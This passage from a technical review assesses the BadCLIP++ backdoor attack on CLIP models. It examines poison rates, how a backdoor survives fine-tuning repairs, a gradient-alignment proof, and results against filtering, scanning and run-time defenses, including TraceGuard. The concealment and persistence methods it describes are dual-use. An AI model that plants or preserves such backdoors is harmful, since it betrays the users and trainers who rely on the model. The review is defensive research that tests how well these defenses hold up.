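| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% | 98.67% |

CleanCLIP removes most of a backdoor planted with the patch or WaNet, but not one planted with BadCLIP. CleanerCLIP and UBT both fail against BadCLIP++, which came out less than two years after them, though they would look almost perfect in an evaluation that included only the three earlier attacks.

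### What a fair adaptive test requires

In an adaptive test, the attacker should know the defense, including its settings, and have enough computing power to optimize against it. BadCLIP++ only partly meets this requirement. It was designed with knowledge of how the main kinds of defense work, but it uses the same attack against all of them instead of adjusting it to each. Failing against BadCLIP++ is strong evidence against a defense in that setting, but a defense that stops BadCLIP++ might still fail against an attack tailored to it.

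The tester should also check that the adapted attack works when there is no defense, because a weak attack makes the defense look strong. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, an attack called mmPoison succeeded 0.04% of the time after CleanCLIP, but only 2.86% of the time before it. The same check matters when an attack evades a detector. One adapted version of BadCLIP++ got nearly all its planted pairs past TraceGuard, but it worked only about 8% of the time even without the filter.

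A test should also report the poison rate and the number of planted pairs. BadCLIP++ used 1,500 planted pairs among 500,000, or 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the backdoor experiments of Carlini and Terzis. Few attackers could plant that share of a web-scale dataset, so the experiment better represents a company that fine-tunes a public CLIP model on outside data than one that trains from scratch on web data.

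The defender should also be allowed to adjust, but the BadCLIP++ experiments used a single learning rate for all four repair methods. The PAR experiments showed that CleanCLIP can remove much more of a backdoor at a higher learning rate, with some loss of accuracy. A repair that fails at one setting may work at another, although a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble finding that setting.

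### The nineteen defenses

In their abstract, Liang and colleagues claim an ASR of 99.99% at a 0.3% poison rate, and an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defenses with less than a 0.8% drop in clean accuracy. Their detailed results support the first claim but not the second. They measured ASR for only eight of the nineteen defenses, and it exceeded 99.90% for four. For the other eleven, they measured how well the defense detected the attack.

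| Point | Defenses | What the defenses rely on | Result against BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | density-based detector (DAO), VDC, PSBD | planted pairs are isolated, mismatched or unusually sensitive to disturbance | caught 68.38%, 58.21% and 0.30% of planted pairs |
| Training | Anti-Backdoor Learning, UBT, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP | planted pairs stand out by their low similarity or can be separated early | ASR of 99.91%, 98.67%, 97.05% and 0.37% |
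| Repair | ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP, TSC | training on clean pairs erases the backdoor | ASR of 99.99%, 99.98%, 96.32% and 99.99% |
| Scanning | DECREE, MM-BD, SEER | a search can find an abnormal shortcut to the target | flagged 10%, 30% and 20% of backdoored models |
| Run time | STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP, DeDe | a triggered picture behaves abnormally when the picture or text changes, or is hard to reconstruct | detection close to guessing |

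The accuracy claim has a similar problem. Clean accuracy fell 0.77 points, from 59.69% to 58.92%, when the team planted the backdoor. After the four repairs, it was between 53.22% and 55.51%. Most of that further loss comes from the repairs, since they also lowered a clean model's accuracy to about 56%.

The filters failed because the planted captions still partly describe their pictures, so neither a mismatch nor an isolated position reliably indicates poison. DAO and VDC each caught more than half of the 1,500 planted pairs but missed about 470 and 630, respectively. VDC also wrongly flagged 29.43% of the clean pairs. The team didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, so the effect on the ASR is unknown.

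PSBD measures how much a model's prediction for each image changes under random disturbance. In this test, it flagged half of the clean pairs and almost none of the planted ones. Reversing its rule would have caught 99.7% of the planted pairs, while still discarding half of the clean data. The attack therefore left a strong trace, but in the opposite direction from the one PSBD's rule assumes.

Among the training methods, SafeCLIP stopped the attack but left a model that Liang and colleagues call almost unusable, with 15.21% accuracy. But SafeCLIP reached only 20.94% in their setup even with clean data, close to the 18.2% that its developers got from scratch on Conceptual Captions. The low accuracy therefore reflects this way of running SafeCLIP more than it reflects BadCLIP++.

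The scanners' failure is the hardest to measure. Every detection rate is a multiple of 10%, so each may come from only ten models. MM-BD and SEER also flagged 10% of the clean models, so their rates for clean and backdoored models differ little.

### Planting data or controlling the training

BadCLIP++ comes in two versions, one for an attacker who only plants data and one for an attacker who controls training. Only the second uses extra loss terms that make the backdoor last. Liang and colleagues don't separate the two attackers in their headline figures, but they do report results without the extra terms.

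| Attack | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, planted data only | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| BadCLIP++, planted data only | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
| BadCLIP++, with control of the training | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

When the attacker only plants data, BadCLIP++ survives CleanCLIP somewhat less well than the older BadCLIP. It is better concealed, but concealment weakens the attack. Giving BadCLIP the more plausible captions, with nothing else changed, cut its undefended ASR from 98.81% to 63.22%, and its ASR after CleanCLIP from 89.60% to 23.95%. The other changes to the planted pairs recovered most of the lost strength.

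The near-perfect persistence applies when the attacker trains the model, so it matters most to someone who downloads a checkpoint. Some of the results for training methods may also depend on the attacker having trained the model, because the team applied Anti-Backdoor Learning and UBT to an already poisoned model and doesn't state which version of the attack had poisoned it.

An attacker who only plants data doesn't need to know the victim's exact architecture. BadCLIP++ prepared planted pairs with a ResNet-50 and used them, without the extra loss terms, to poison other image-text models. Without a defense, the ASR was 98.74% on a ViT-B/32 and between 76.92% and 86.11% on three models with different designs. The attacker still needs a public CLIP model to prepare the pairs.

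### What the proof establishes

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that fine-tuning on clean data need not erase the backdoor. Let $L_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered pictures match the attacker's target. Let $g_{bd}$ be its gradient, and $g_{ft}$ the gradient of the clean fine-tuning loss. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the backdoor loss by at most

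$$\Delta L_{bd}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{bd},g_{ft}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_{bd}\,\eta^2\lVert g_{ft}\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa_{bd}$ limits how sharply the loss curves. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, so a step that improves the model on clean data can also strengthen the backdoor. The second term works against this, but it shrinks faster as the learning rate falls.

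Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.2 and $\kappa_{bd}$ is 10. The bound is then $-0.2\eta+5\eta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.01 it is −0.0015, so the backdoor loss must fall. At 0.1 it is +0.03, so fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor.

The gradients don't oppose each other if

$$m>\kappa(G)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the distance between the centres of the real banana pictures and of pictures of other things, and $\varepsilon$ is at least the distance between the centres of the triggered pictures and of the real banana pictures. The condition number $\kappa(G)$ measures how unevenly a change in the weights moves embeddings in different directions. It is 1 if the effect is the same in every direction and can be much larger. With $m=0.6$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the condition holds only if $\kappa(G)$ is below 6.

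The argument also applies only inside a trust region, the set of weights for which one of the attacker's added losses stays small. An attacker who controls training uses the added losses to move the model into this region, but one who only plants data cannot, which is consistent with the drop to 81.13% after CleanCLIP.

Even inside the region, the guarantee is weaker than the abstract suggests. The condition above allows the gradients to be exactly at right angles. The first term is then zero, and if the loss curves at all, no learning rate makes the bound negative. The result also covers only one step, whereas the repairs in these experiments took more than 15,000, and the conditions would have to hold at each one. The proof also limits the backdoor loss, while the abstract describes "a non-increasing upper bound on attack success rates". Taken literally, that bound would limit how well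 the attack works, the reverse of what the team wants to prove.

The proof is best read as an explanation of why gentle fine-tuning on clean data can fail, and it gives little reason to expect every repair to fail. PAR deliberately moves the encoders far from their old state, so it may well leave the trust region. GARD trains on disturbed pictures as well as clean ones. The nineteen defenses include neither. Wang and colleagues tested GARD on BadCLIP, where it cut the ASR below 1%, but not on BadCLIP++.

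### Why TraceGuard's test ended at 4%

Li and colleagues reran BadCLIP++ on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, apparently with 300 planted pairs, the same 0.3% poison rate as in the original study. The ASR, averaged over three training runs, was 88.67% without a defense and 4.20% after filtering with TraceGuard. In a separate test with 20% poison, the ASR fell from 99.20% to 4.00%.

The remaining 4% is probably ordinary classification error. When the team removed every planted pair, the ASR was still 5.60%, so even a model trained without the trigger assigns some triggered pictures to the target class. Clean accuracy was about 98% before filtering, so the classification test must also have been much easier than ImageNet's 1,000-class test.

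These results are compatible with those of Liang and colleagues. TraceGuard acts before training and is not one of their nineteen defenses. If it removes the planted pairs, the model never learns the backdoor, so the backdoor's resistance to forgetting doesn't matter. However, a filter is useless against an attacker who trains the model and releases only the weights. TraceGuard's success may also depend on the exact dataset and encoder, since it missed every planted pair at the four other poison rates tested below 5%.

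The two studies also disagree about defenses that both of them tested.

| Defense | In the BadCLIP++ study | In the TraceGuard study |
|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | ASR still 97.05% | ASR fell by 85.4 points |
| BDetCLIP | detection close to guessing | ASR fell by 83.3 points |
| CleanCLIP | ASR still 99.98% | ASR fell by 4.0 points |
| VDC | caught 58.21% of planted pairs | caught 89.67% |
| Density-based detector | caught 68.38% of planted pairs | caught 6.33% |

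The two teams agree only that CleanCLIP fails. Different settings explain some of the disagreement. For example, the BadCLIP++ team let a pair pass VDC if it scored above 0.25, while VDC's developers required 0.5, and a lower threshold catches fewer planted pairs. The difference for RoCLIP is too large to dismiss and has no clear explanation. Until a third team runs both setups, a trainer shouldn't rely on RoCLIP or BDetCLIP to stop this attack.

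### Ten defenses compared

The table lists one defense from each of the ten approaches covered so far. For the cleaning of treated art, the "attack" is the protection the artist applied.

| Defense | Stage | What the user must trust | Largest test | Strongest attack faced | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check | download | the curator's first copy | 3.3 million images | pictures swapped on expired domains | none known; planting before the crawl avoids it |
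| Density-based detector | filtering | that planted pairs are rare | about 12 million pairs | BadCLIP++ | yes, with control of training |
| TraceGuard | filtering | a public CLIP model | 0.6 million examples | BadCLIP++ | yes, on three attacks |
| SafeCLIP | training | that most pairs are genuine | about 3 million pairs | BadCLIP++ | yes, on its warm-up |
| CleanCLIP | repair | 100,000 or more clean pairs | OpenAI's CLIP | BadCLIP++ | partly: BadCLIP++ targets fine-tuning in general |
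| GARD | repair | 20,000 clean photos | OpenAI's CLIP | BadCLIP and BadVision | yes, two strategies |
| DECREE | scanning | 1,000 unlabelled pictures | 444 encoders | BadCLIP++ and BadVision | yes |
| BDetCLIP | run time | class names and a few clean pictures | 50,000 pictures | BadCLIP++ | none known |
| NDDL | run time | clean prompts | Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 | STEBA | none known |
| Noisy upscaling | cleaning treated art | an image upscaler | 180 pictures by ten artists | Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze 2.1 came out in response |

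Apart from the hash check, which needs no training, none of the data and training defenses was tested on more than about 12 million pairs, a small fraction of a web-scale dataset. The "yes" entries also call for some caution because each defense's own developers ran the adaptive test. Another team may find a stronger attack, as the GARD team did against InverTune.
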